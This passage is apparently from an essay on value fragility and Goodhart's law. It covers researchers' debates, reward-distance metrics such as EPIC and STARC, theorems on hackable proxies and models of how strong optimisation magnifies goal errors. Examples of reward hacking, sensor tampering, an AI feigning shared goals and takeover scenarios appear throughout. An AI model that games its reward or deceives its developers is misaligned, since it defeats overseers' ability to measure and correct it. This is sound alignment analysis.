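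Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. The ranking of answers is still correct, so optimising the reward does no harm. Whether other errors do harm depends on whether they favour particular behaviours that the search can find.

The medical model also ended up somewhat worse than at its peak, with an independent score of roughly 28%, but that is far from losing nearly all value. However, a few hundred training steps on a fairly small model apply much less pressure than premise 3 assumes. These results support Soares's claim that high scores and real quality diverge, but we can't tell from them how much value would remain after a much harder search.

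Faces and values also differ in a way that favours Soares. People are nearly perfect judges of whether something is a face but, as Ronny Fernandez pointed out in the same discussion, they are much worse at judging whether a possible world is good.

### Fragile to what?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thought Grace's objection was incomplete. She asked whether values *close* to human ones are good enough, but nobody had defined "close". Two descriptions of human values might seem nearly identical to a person but be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, or the reverse. Value might well be robust by a human sense of distance and fragile by other measures. He thought many mathematically simple measures do make it fragile.

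Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, answered that machine learning seems good at learning suitable distances. He expected vision models with richer data to acquire roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values, and he saw no way to check that a system's concept of value matched ours. He compared this to building the world's largest bridge, which he wouldn't do without simulations, even if data on earlier bridges were comforting. They were partly answering different questions, since Shah wanted to predict what would probably happen and Wentworth wanted to know what anyone could verify.

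Turner thought that choosing a distance still didn't settle whether value is fragile. He argued that fragility is how much the value of the outcome changes when the goals of whoever is steering change a little, and that this depends on what the agent does with its goals. A maximiser with a slightly flawed goal may do terrible things, while a milder optimiser with the same flaw may not. Two people who agree completely about the distance can therefore disagree about fragility because they expect different futures. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over suddenly will call value fragile, and someone who expects gradual change with many chances to correct mistakes will deny it.

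Wentworth wanted to keep such details out, so that people could work out the answer once and reuse it in different scenarios. He and Turner settled on a formulation that partly achieved this. Let W be the set of world states a system can bring about, u the right utility function and u′ the slightly wrong one. Value is fragile to the error if choosing the best state in W according to u′ leads to high regret. The scenario determines W, while the distance depends only on u and u′. The formulation doesn't neatly cover a milder optimiser, which doesn't choose the best state according to u′, so Turner's point still partly holds.

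Wentworth also suggested a toy model. Near its best point, a smooth utility function is shaped like a hilltop, and value falls away faster in some directions than in others. Take two features of the world, x and y, each measured from its ideal level, with

u(x, y) = 100 − 0.1x² − 10y².

Suppose x is how warm the climate is and y is how much control people have over their own lives. If the wrong goal shifts the outcome by 3 units along x, its value drops from 100 to 99.1, while the same shift along y lowers it to 10. In general, the directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives, and the eigenvalues, here −0.2 and −20, give the steepness. If the system can't alter y, perhaps because a constitution protects it, the errors it can still make reduce the value only slightly.

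The result reverses under a different measure of error. Suppose that training adds a mistaken bonus to the utility function, worth 2 points for each unit of x, instead of shifting the outcome directly. The mistaken utility function peaks at x = 10, which loses 10 points of real value. The same bonus on y moves the optimum by only 0.1 units and loses 0.1 points, because the penalty on y is steep. The steep direction is therefore fragile if distance means a shift in the outcome, but robust if it means a linear bonus added to the utility function. Wentworth seems to be right that the question has no answer until someone picks a measure, and there are several formal candidates.

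The model is also consistent with both Yudkowsky's examples and Grace's objection. The best point stays the same if the weight on y falls from 10 to 9, but if y is removed from the utility function altogether, the function no longer determines its value, and the outcome could end up anywhere along the steep direction.

Wentworth warned that the model had a very long list of problems. An obvious one is that the hilltop shape holds only near the best point, but an optimiser with a wrong goal may move far from it.

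### Reflection and the strength of optimisation

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines fragility for any two agents whose values differ slightly after reflection. Value is fragile if a future that one of them optimises very intensely would be worth little to the other. He separates this from the claim that agents who start out slightly different will still disagree after reflecting. Two sisters who argue about eating meat might come to agree after enough reflection. Their present quarrel then wouldn't matter in the long run, even if value were extremely fragile. One needs both claims to get from small psychological differences to very different futures.

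Carlsmith thinks the claim about reflection is probably false in its strong form, since he expects that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. He also gives cases where value is not fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip should be delighted with a future run by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would be disappointed with a future run by that agent. If one agent cares somewhat about how things go by another's standards, its ideal future may suit the other quite well. And people who mainly want to prevent suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips if nothing in it suffers.

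His other distinction is between extreme and mild optimisation. The paperclip example makes fragility look too easy to establish, because a paperclip maker's goal is so different from human values that even mild optimisation would produce little that people value. Carlsmith prefers to imagine a system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly flawed concepts of all three. In everyday situations it would presumably behave much like a system with the right concepts. The two would behave differently only when searching a much larger range of options, and he considers it an open question how much larger.

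A powerful system doesn't have to search that hard. In the standard picture, it always wants more resources and cares equally about all future times. Carlsmith points out that these are substantive assumptions about its values and don't follow from its intelligence. A system might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1%, which would give it much less reason to go to extremes. He doesn't think either Yudkowsky's examples or the general argument from Goodhart's law is enough for us to tell when human value is fragile.

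Even the sentence "optimising a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster" has more than one meaning. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two readings by the order of their quantifiers:

- For every wrong goal, there is some amount of optimisation that makes it dangerous.
- There is some amount of optimisation that makes every wrong goal dangerous.

The second claim is much stronger. Under the first, the amount of optimisation that becomes dangerous could keep growing as the goal gets closer to the right one, so a system whose concept of honesty was very slightly wrong might be safe at any achievable level of optimisation.

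## Measuring the distance between two goals

Some wrong goals stay fairly harmless however hard a system optimises them. Wentworth and Turner asked when choosing the outcome that scores best on a slightly wrong goal leads to high regret. For one measure of distance, we can answer this with a few lines of algebra.

### Uniform error

Let U be the intended goal and V the trained goal, each scoring outcomes from 0 to 1. The uniform error ε is the largest gap between them over all outcomes. As before, x* is the best outcome by U and x′ is the one that the optimiser picks, in this case by V. Adding and subtracting V at both outcomes gives

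regret = U(x*) − U(x′) = [U(x*) − V(x*)] + [V(x*) − V(x′)] + [V(x′) − U(x′)].

The first bracket is at most ε, because U and V never differ by more than that, and so is the last. The middle bracket is zero or negative, because x′ has the highest score by V. Therefore

regret ≤ 2ε.

If ε is 0.02, the system can lose as much as 0.04, but no more. Suppose the best outcome is worth 0.70 and another is worth 0.66, and V scores both at 0.68. The optimiser may then pick the worse one.

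The proof does not depend on how hard the system searches. A search that stops within η of the top score by V can lose up to 2ε + η, so weaker optimisation only loosens the bound. The bound also holds for gambles, because if two scores never differ by more than ε, neither do their averages. It holds for tasks with many steps as well. Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each step's reward by a further factor γ, slightly below 1. An error of ε at every step then adds up to at most ε/(1 − γ), but the total reward available grows in the same proportion, so the loss is still at most 4% of it.

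Premise 3 is therefore false for a goal with a small uniform error, so anyone who defends it has to expect a different kind of error.

The 4% is a share of the whole scale, however. If 0 stands for the worst thing that could possibly happen, most of the scale may consist of horrors. Today's world might score 0.95 and a wonderful future 0.98, in which case a loss of 0.04 would leave people worse off than they are now. An ε of 0.02 is small only in comparison with the differences that people care about. (Grace would compare it with the differences among people.)

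Training can go wrong in two places, so there are two errors to add up. Let R be the training signal. By the triangle inequality, for every outcome,

|U − V| ≤ |U − R| + |R − V|.

If the signal is within 0.02 of the intended goal and the trained goal is within 0.03 of the signal, the uniform error between the trained and intended goals is at most 0.05 and the regret at most 0.10. The actual error may be lower because the two gaps can cancel. For example, raters might slightly overvalue confident answers, and the system might learn only part of that bias. In CoinRun, the signal matched the intended goal exactly, and the whole problem came from the gap between the signal and the trained goal.

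### Average error

Developers usually measure average error instead, which is the gap between two goals averaged over some set of examples. It gives no comparable guarantee.

Suppose a million outcomes have true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.99. V scores them all correctly except the worst, which has a true value of 0 but gets a score of 1. V's average error is one millionth, but an optimiser that maximises V picks the worst outcome and gets a true value of 0 instead of 0.99, the largest possible loss.

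Now suppose V's only mistake is to give the best outcome a score of 0. The average error is almost the same as before, but the optimiser picks the second-best outcome and loses only about a millionth of a point. The average error therefore doesn't show whether a mistake is disastrous or trivial, which is why Grace's critics worried more about hacked sensors than about small errors everywhere.

A low average error puts some limit on the largest error. If an outcome makes up a share p of the data and the average error is e, the error on that outcome is at most e/p, since a larger one would push the average above e by itself. This limit is weak when p is small. To guarantee that no error exceeds 0.02 among a million equally common outcomes, developers would need an average error of at most 0.00000002. Many training methods minimise the average *squared* error, and the limit is then √(e/p), where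 e is the average squared error. With the same million outcomes, an average squared error of one in a million allows an error of 1 on a single outcome. If an outcome never appears in the data, p is zero and there is no limit.

Getting from average squared error to a limit on regret also requires coverage, meaning how well the data include what an optimised system will go on to do. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage argument to derive such a limit. Before measuring the error, it subtracts from each score the average score for its prompt, which removes the harmless part of the error that affects every reply to the prompt equally.

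They also compare fitting a reward model to numerical ratings with fitting it to the differences between ratings of replies to the same prompt. In their simplest setting, where training selects from a finite list of candidate reward functions, fitting differences avoids errors caused by quirks of the prompt. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, either method can do better, because differences remove this bias but may be noisier.

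### Why raw differences mislead

Even uniform error can be large between two goals that lead to identical behaviour. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of multiplying every reward by a thousand, which changes the numbers enormously but leaves every choice the same. Conversely, a reward that runs from −0.001 to 0.001 is very close to its own negative, although the two rank everything in opposite orders. The 2ε bound still holds for this pair, but it is useless because it allows a loss as large as the whole scale.

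A less obvious change is potential shaping. Let s be the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Shaping adds a term that depends on a function Φ of the state:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points on reaching the depot, and Φ measures how near it is. Ignoring discounting, the robot now gains a point for each step towards the depot and loses one for each step away. Going round in circles earns nothing, because the gains and losses cancel. Over a whole journey, the extra points depend only on where the robot started and finished. With discounting and an endless task, only the start matters, and the robot can't change where it started. The best policy is therefore the same with or without the extra points. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.)

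Any added term that isn't potential shaping will change the best policies for some reward in some environment. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a racing game in which a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Each circuit added more reward, which never happens with potential shaping.

### The EPIC distance

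Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both rescaling and shaping. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving state s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels the change. The other terms cancel the rest of the shaping in the same way, so a reward and its shaped version have the same standard form.

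The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over some chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. (A transition is one step from a state, by an action, to another state.) The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Correlation ignores scale, so D is 0 for equivalent rewards. It is about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tried this on a grid of nine squares. Two rewards that looked quite different had a distance of 0 because they differed only by shaping and rescaling. Two others, called Path and Cliff, had a distance of 0.27, although an agent that always moved where it intended would follow the same route for either. Someone who watched only that agent would conclude that the rewards were equivalent. The best routes differ when the floor is slippery, because under the Cliff reward the agent should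 then take a detour that loses one point to avoid any risk of slipping into squares with a four-point penalty.

EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret. For rewards R₁ and R₂, an agent that follows the best policy for R₂ loses, by the standard of R₁, at most

16 K ‖R₁‖ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the rewards and K measures poor coverage. If one of the two best policies makes some transition a hundred times as often as the coverage distribution does, K must be at least 100. As D goes to zero, so does the regret, even in environments that nobody has tested.

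However, the bound can be very loose. With nine states, five actions, and coverage spread evenly over every conceivable transition, K could be as high as 9 × 9 × 5 = 405. If γ is 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1, the bound multiplies D by 648,000. No policy in that world could lose more than 200 points anyway, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.0003.

Poor coverage also causes problems in practice. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward, called Mirage, to defeat their own method. The task was to steer around a wall to a goal. Mirage matched the real reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall from the agent, where it was higher than at the goal. On transitions from random movement, Mirage had an EPIC distance of only 0.017 from the real reward, because random movement rarely reached that spot. A reward learned from preference comparisons was farther away,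 at 0.069. But agents trained on the learned reward scored −5.57 by the real reward, close to the −5.19 of agents trained on the real reward, while agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4.

The distance fell to 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, who had even less reason to go near the spot. A mixture of expert and random movement gave a distance of 0.397, exposing the error, because the expert's moves got around the wall and the random ones strayed from the route. But Gleave and colleagues knew there was a mirage to find, which developers of a real system would not know.

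The same maze also produced a failure that nobody designed. Some methods learn a reward from an expert's behaviour while training a policy alongside it. Two such methods produced policies that scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as training on the real reward. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the two learned rewards, the new policies scored −27.3 and −30.7. The learned rewards seem to have been reasonable for the moves that the original policies made, but wrong about moves that a new policy would try. Low error on the data and good behaviour during training did not rule out a large regret later.

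EPIC's standard form also evaluates rewards on physically impossible transitions, because it draws the states S and S′ independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this takes a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate, and proposes a distance that takes the environment into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with data that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

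### STARC metrics

Skalse, Motwani, Gleave and their co-authors make two further criticisms of EPIC. First, its guarantee compares regret with the size of the rewards, when it should compare regret with the gap between the best and worst policies. If that gap is one point, a policy that loses one point has lost everything it could have gained, even if individual rewards run into the thousands. Second, EPIC can give a positive distance between two rewards that rank every policy identically.

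Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC metrics, for Standardised Reward Comparison. To compute one:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes shaping and any other change that leaves the expected reward for each action alone. For example, an action might lead to two equally likely results that pay 10 and 0. Changing the payments to 5 and 5 makes no difference to the ranking of policies.
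2. Divide each standard form by its size, to remove the scale.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The calculation is short when there is only one decision to make. Suppose someone has to choose between three flats that are really worth 40, 60 and 80 points to her. The standard form here is each score minus the average. It is then divided by its size, which is the square root of the sum of its squares. The distance between two sets of scores is the ordinary straight-line distance between the results. The real scores become (−20, 0, 20) and then, after division by 28.3, (−0.71, 0, 0.71). If an estate agent swaps the scores of the top two flats, the result is (−0.71, 0.71, 0), at a distance of 1 from the real scores.

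| Scores | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | Raw distance | EPIC | STARC | Share of range lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores | 40 | 60 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Same, out of ten | 4 | 6 | 8 | 96.9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Estate agent's | 40 | 80 | 60 | 28.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Reversed | 80 | 60 | 40 | 56.6 | 1 | 2 | 100% |

Raw distance ranks the scores out of ten as the worst of the three, even though they are perfectly good. The standardised distances rank all three correctly. In this example, the EPIC distance is exactly half the distance given by this STARC metric. That ratio can change when an action has more than one possible result, because EPIC counts a change in payments from 10 and 0 to 5 and 5 as a real difference between the rewards.

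The guarantee for STARC metrics works in both directions. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π according to R₁, and d for the distance. If R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ b × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d

for some constant b. So moving from any policy to one that R₂ ranks higher can lose only a limited share of what was at stake. There is also a constant a such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with these properties agree up to constant factors, and conclude that they have more or less settled how to measure the difference between rewards.

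But the constants matter a great deal. In the example with a million outcomes, where V is wrong only about the worst one, the distance calculated as for the flats is about 0.0035, yet the optimiser still loses the entire range. The guarantee holds only because b must be at least 286 for this problem, and that minimum grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. A small distance, like a small average error, therefore doesn't by itself show that the loss will be small.

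Another STARC metric would reveal the problem. It divides each goal by its range and takes the largest gap on any outcome. Under this metric the distance is about 1, and the same argument that gave the 2ε bound shows that b is only 2. By the theorem, the two metrics differ by at most a constant factor, but with a million outcomes that factor is very large. The metric with the useful guarantee is again uniform error, applied to the standardised goals.

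In experiments, STARC metrics predicted regret better than earlier metrics did. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random worlds and compared distance with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for a STARC metric that measured size in the same way, and 0.873 for one that measured size differently. Random rewards probably seldom contain one rare and enormous error, so these figures are a better guide to typical cases than to the worst cases.

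In larger environments, the distance must be estimated from samples, which adds error. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped version was 0.90, when the true distance was zero. The estimate for the negative of the reward was 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, which is useful for comparing them, but no one could have told from the 0.90 that the regret was zero. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions.

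### Proxies that are safe under every policy

Perhaps the distance need not be small, and a proxy could leave out a great deal as long as improving the proxy score never made things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. They asked when an unhackable proxy exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1 point, but the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between, because the unrewarded kitchen can never be worth more than a room that the proxy counts. If she rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning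 the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

Even the better proxy can rank robots in the wrong order when one of them acts at random. For example, one robot might always clean only the kitchen, while a second cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing. The kitchen robot scores 1 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. The second robot averages 0.5 on the true reward and 0.33 on the proxy, so the proxy ranks it above the kitchen robot even though its true reward is lower.

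The same trick works in general. Suppose the true reward and the proxy share a best policy and a worst one. For any other policy, one mixture of the best and worst matches its true reward, and one matches its proxy reward. If these mixtures have different proportions, any mixture with proportions in between scores higher than the original policy on one reward and lower on the other. In the example, the proportions were 1/3 and 0, and 1/6 lies between them. The two rewards avoid this disagreement only if the proportions match for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically.

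The full theorem covers policies without memory, for which the proof is harder. It assumes a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step, but nothing about how the environment works. If the set of available policies allows the action probabilities to vary a little in every direction, then an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or treat them all as equal. The same holds if the set includes only policies that score nearly as high as possible, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

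Useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which fails in a degenerate case where the policies differ along only one line. The paper also extends the theory to a system with the right goal but wrong beliefs about what its actions lead to. Here, too, if the set of policies has volume, an imperfect world model that matters at all will rank some pair of policies wrongly, unless it ranks every pair correctly. The exception for finite lists doesn't carry over, so even a short list of policies may not be safe from a faulty model. However, the paper finds a limited planning horizon within which any such mistake is small.

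These results are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they may seem. A proxy with a uniform error of 0.02 will usually be hackable, because it will get some close comparisons wrong, but optimising it still loses at most 0.04. In the cleaning robot example, if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points but the owner rewards them equally, the proxy is hackable. It ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more than the other two combined. But a robot that maximises this proxy cleans all three rooms and loses nothing.

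Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy score and a high real value as a failure, even if training is very unlikely to produce that policy, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also say that nobody had yet rigorously shown that slight errors in a reward could be catastrophic.

Under a later definition, reward hacking occurs only if fully optimising the proxy leaves things worse than some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. The proxy must also correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, so that it was a sensible thing to optimise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves that its method of correcting a reward prevents this kind of hacking. The equal rewards for the three rooms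 would also be safe by this standard.

The correlation alone doesn't determine the result. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a lower bound on a policy's true reward, and shows that for any positive correlation, however low, there is some environment where maximising this bound yields the best possible policy. In the example with a million outcomes, the correlation was almost perfect, yet the optimiser lost everything.

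### What can be measured in practice

If V's error were small on every outcome, optimising V would do little harm, but developers have no way to check this. If they test 10,000 outcomes drawn at random from the million and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that V is badly wrong about fewer than 300. But one such outcome can be enough to make the optimiser choose badly, and if there is only one, the tests had a 1% chance of including it.

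Testing works better if both goals give similar scores to similar outcomes. If neither goal's score can change by more than L per unit of distance, and every outcome lies within h of a tested one, the uniform error is at most the largest error in the tests plus 2Lh. Gleave and colleagues use a similar assumption to extend their bound to continuous environments. But the number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty features with ten levels each give 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to test at a billion per second. The assumption is also doubtful where a small physical change, such as one that fools a sensor, greatly changes an outcome's value.

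The formal distances also require someone to evaluate both goals. Developers can query a reward model as often as they like, but they can only estimate the intended goal from people's judgements, and a language model's trained goal isn't written down anywhere. Watching what the system does is a poor substitute. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks A first, B second and C third, and an agent that has learned to rank C above B. The agent goes to A every time, so nobody notices the error until A is unavailable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

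When the true reward is unavailable, one suggestion is to compare reward models produced by different methods and put more trust in those that agree. This should catch errors specific to one method, but not errors that the models share. For example, models trained on ratings from people who were fooled by the same hacked sensors would agree closely.

People could get by with fewer checks because the 2ε proof uses the error at only two outcomes, x* and x′. If V underrates x*, the system misses an opportunity, but the disasters come from overrating x′, a single outcome that people could inspect before they let the system bring it about. They would need to know what the system was going to do and be able to tell whether the outcome would be good.

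## How strong optimisation magnifies errors in a goal

An error of at most ε on every outcome limits the loss to 2ε, but a small average error still allows a few outcomes to be badly overrated. A light search will probably miss these. A harder search is more likely to find one, but also more likely to find outcomes that really are excellent. Several mathematical models compare the two effects.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

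Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. All four could happen to the flat hunter in the earlier examples.

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise. A friend rates the flats for her, honestly but a bit erratically. The flat with the highest rating is probably good, but the friend has probably overrated it too.
- In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in ordinary cases and fails in extreme ones. She sorts fifty thousand listings by floor area and gets the disused warehouse.
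- In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. She notices that flats with fresh flowers in the photographs tend to be nice, because careful owners buy flowers, so she puts flowers in her own dingy flat.
- In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the proxy for their own ends. Landlords learn that she sorts by floor area and start counting the balcony.

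Hacking the sensors is a case of causal Goodhart, because the AI system changes the readings without improving what they are meant to measure. A system that pretends to share its developers' goal would be a case of adversarial Goodhart. The general argument for premise 3 does not depend on tampering or deceit, so it must rely on extremal Goodhart.

Carlsmith spells out how that argument would go. Two goals may agree fairly well over the range of outcomes people are used to, but an extreme optimiser searches a much larger range, where the agreement breaks down. The outcome it ranks highest is then no better, judged by the right goal, than a random outcome from that range, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little. Carlsmith adds that anyone making this argument has to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

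Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why it might. One is that the proxy simplifies a relationship observed only over a narrow range. Suppose a farmer's records cover fields with up to 5 kg of fertiliser, and x kg adds 10x − 0.1x² kg to the harvest. Over that range, the straight line 10x is off by at most 2.5 kg. But a system that uses the line to decide how much to spread, and has 100 kg available, will spread all of it. The line predicts an extra 1,000 kg of crops, but the actual gain is zero. Spreading only 50 kg would have added 250 kg.

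The other reason is that different rules may apply in extreme cases, so even a perfect fit to the ordinary cases wouldn't help. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The relationship between the reading and the damage to buildings then changes, and no amount of data from calm days would show it.

### Independent errors and their tails

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied a model simple enough to solve. Let U be the true value of an outcome and V its proxy score, with

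V = U + X,

where X is an error that has nothing to do with U. Optimising harder again means raising a threshold t on the proxy score, and the result is a random draw from the outcomes that pass.

Suppose that U and X both follow bell curves centred on zero. Among outcomes with a proxy score of v, the average true value is

v × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the variances are equal, the average true value is half the proxy score, however high the score. If the error has four times the variance of the true value, it is a fifth. Harder optimisation therefore always helps, although the proxy exaggerates by how much.

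This happens because values on a bell curve quickly become rarer as they get further from the average. Of the outcomes at least four standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. If the true value and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, the most likely way to score 6 is to have a true value of 3 and an error of 3. That combination is about 8,000 times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 6.

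The result changes if the error has a heavy tail. Suppose true values still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the proxy is exactly right for 999 outcomes in every thousand. The remaining one has an error of at least 1, and that error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. One in eight of these errors therefore exceeds 2, and one in a thousand exceeds 10. The table compares this proxy with one whose error follows a bell curve with the same spread as the true values.

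| Lowest proxy score accepted | Average true value, bell-curve error | Average true value, rare heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

The proxy with rare errors works better under light optimisation, and someone testing on ordinary outcomes would prefer it, but it becomes nearly useless under heavy optimisation. A true value above 10 occurs about once in 10²³ outcomes, while an error above 10 occurs once in a million. Almost every outcome that scores 10 therefore does so because of a large error, which is unrelated to its true value.

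Thomas and Kwa prove that this happens in general if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the tail of the true value. As the threshold rises, the average true value returns to what it was without optimisation. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential curve, as a bell curve's is, and the true value has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit. If the true value has the heavier tail, the error falls back to its average instead. The outcome therefore depends on which of the two is more prone to extremes, and the typical size of the error hardly matters.

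The worst result in this model is that optimisation achieves nothing. A commenter objected that "catastrophic" was the wrong word, since being no better off than at the start isn't very bad, and an AI company might even find it reassuring. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on a new task completely forgets an old one. They agreed that active harm can't occur in their model, because if the error is independent of the true value, selecting for high error leaves the true value at its average. To get harm, they would have had to assume something about how the error depends on the true value, and they thought extremal Goodhart was the more important problem.

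However, they pointed out that "no better than average" can still be bad, depending on what the average is taken over. If it covers the replies a language model would have given before tuning, the result is an ordinary reply and some wasted effort. If it covers all the states that a superintelligent system could bring about, the result is a world in a random state, which would be a global catastrophe. Carlsmith's version of the extremal argument uses the second average. The model doesn't show which average is appropriate for a real system.

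### When the error depends on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, and readers of the post challenged it. One gave the example of a person judging research proposals written by an AI system. A capable judge's opinion is normally a good guide to quality, but it is no guide at all if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The error then doesn't behave like random noise.

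The good result for light tails can fail if the error depends on the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the proxy adds an independent bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2, the average true value rises by a fifth of a point for each point of proxy score. If the proxy instead has no error when the true value is below −1 or above 1, and the same error as before in between, it is more accurate overall, but the average true value falls back to zero under strong optimisation. This is because an outcome worth 6 or more turns up about once in a billion, while a mediocre outcome that the proxy scores at 6 or more turns up about once in 800. In the original version, good outcomes could be overrated too, so they made up more of the top scores.

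Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop independence altogether and sort the possible results into four classes.

| Class | What happens as optimisation increases |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The true value approaches its maximum, and the proxy still helps to tell good outcomes from better ones |
| Benign | The true value approaches its maximum, but the correlation between proxy and true value among the remaining outcomes fades to zero |
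| Weak | The average true value stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average true value falls to its minimum |

The failure in Thomas and Kwa's model is weak. Bell curves give the benign class, even when the error and the true value are correlated. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the error tends to be larger for better outcomes. As the threshold t rises, the average true value approaches

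t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 4 and b = 1, an uncorrelated error gives 0.8t. A covariance of 1 lowers this to about 0.71t, because the error accounts for more of each high score. A covariance of −1 raises it to t, because the proxy tends to underrate good outcomes, so an outcome must be better to reach the same score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes the result always positive, but otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the true value falls by a quarter of a point for every point the proxy score rises. In that case, the proxy and the true value are negatively correlated even among ordinary outcomes, so developers should notice the problem before they optimise anything.

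They also construct a case of strong Goodhart. The true value is never negative and averages 1 without optimisation, and large errors occur only where it is close to zero. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the average true value is about 0.0001 once the threshold reaches 100. With a lighter tail, where the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail does more damage here because it makes the true value fall faster as the error grows. So when the error depends on the true value, knowing how heavy the error's tail is isn't enough to predict the result.

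Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more general conclusion. Like premise 1, their argument starts from an unavoidable gap between what developers want and what training produces. Developers can't write the goal down, so they can't measure the tail of the gap or know in advance when optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems and want a limit on how hard anyone optimises them.

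This argument is weak where it moves from an unavoidable gap to strong Goodhart. Maier and colleagues say that avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have a lighter tail than the goal. They doubt that it does, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that a proxy leaves unconstrained. But a heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal produces only weak Goodhart. Strong Goodhart also requires the large errors to fall where the true value is low. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions.

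### Goals that leave something out

Large errors might occur where the true value is low because good things compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

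One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers leave well-being out of the goal.

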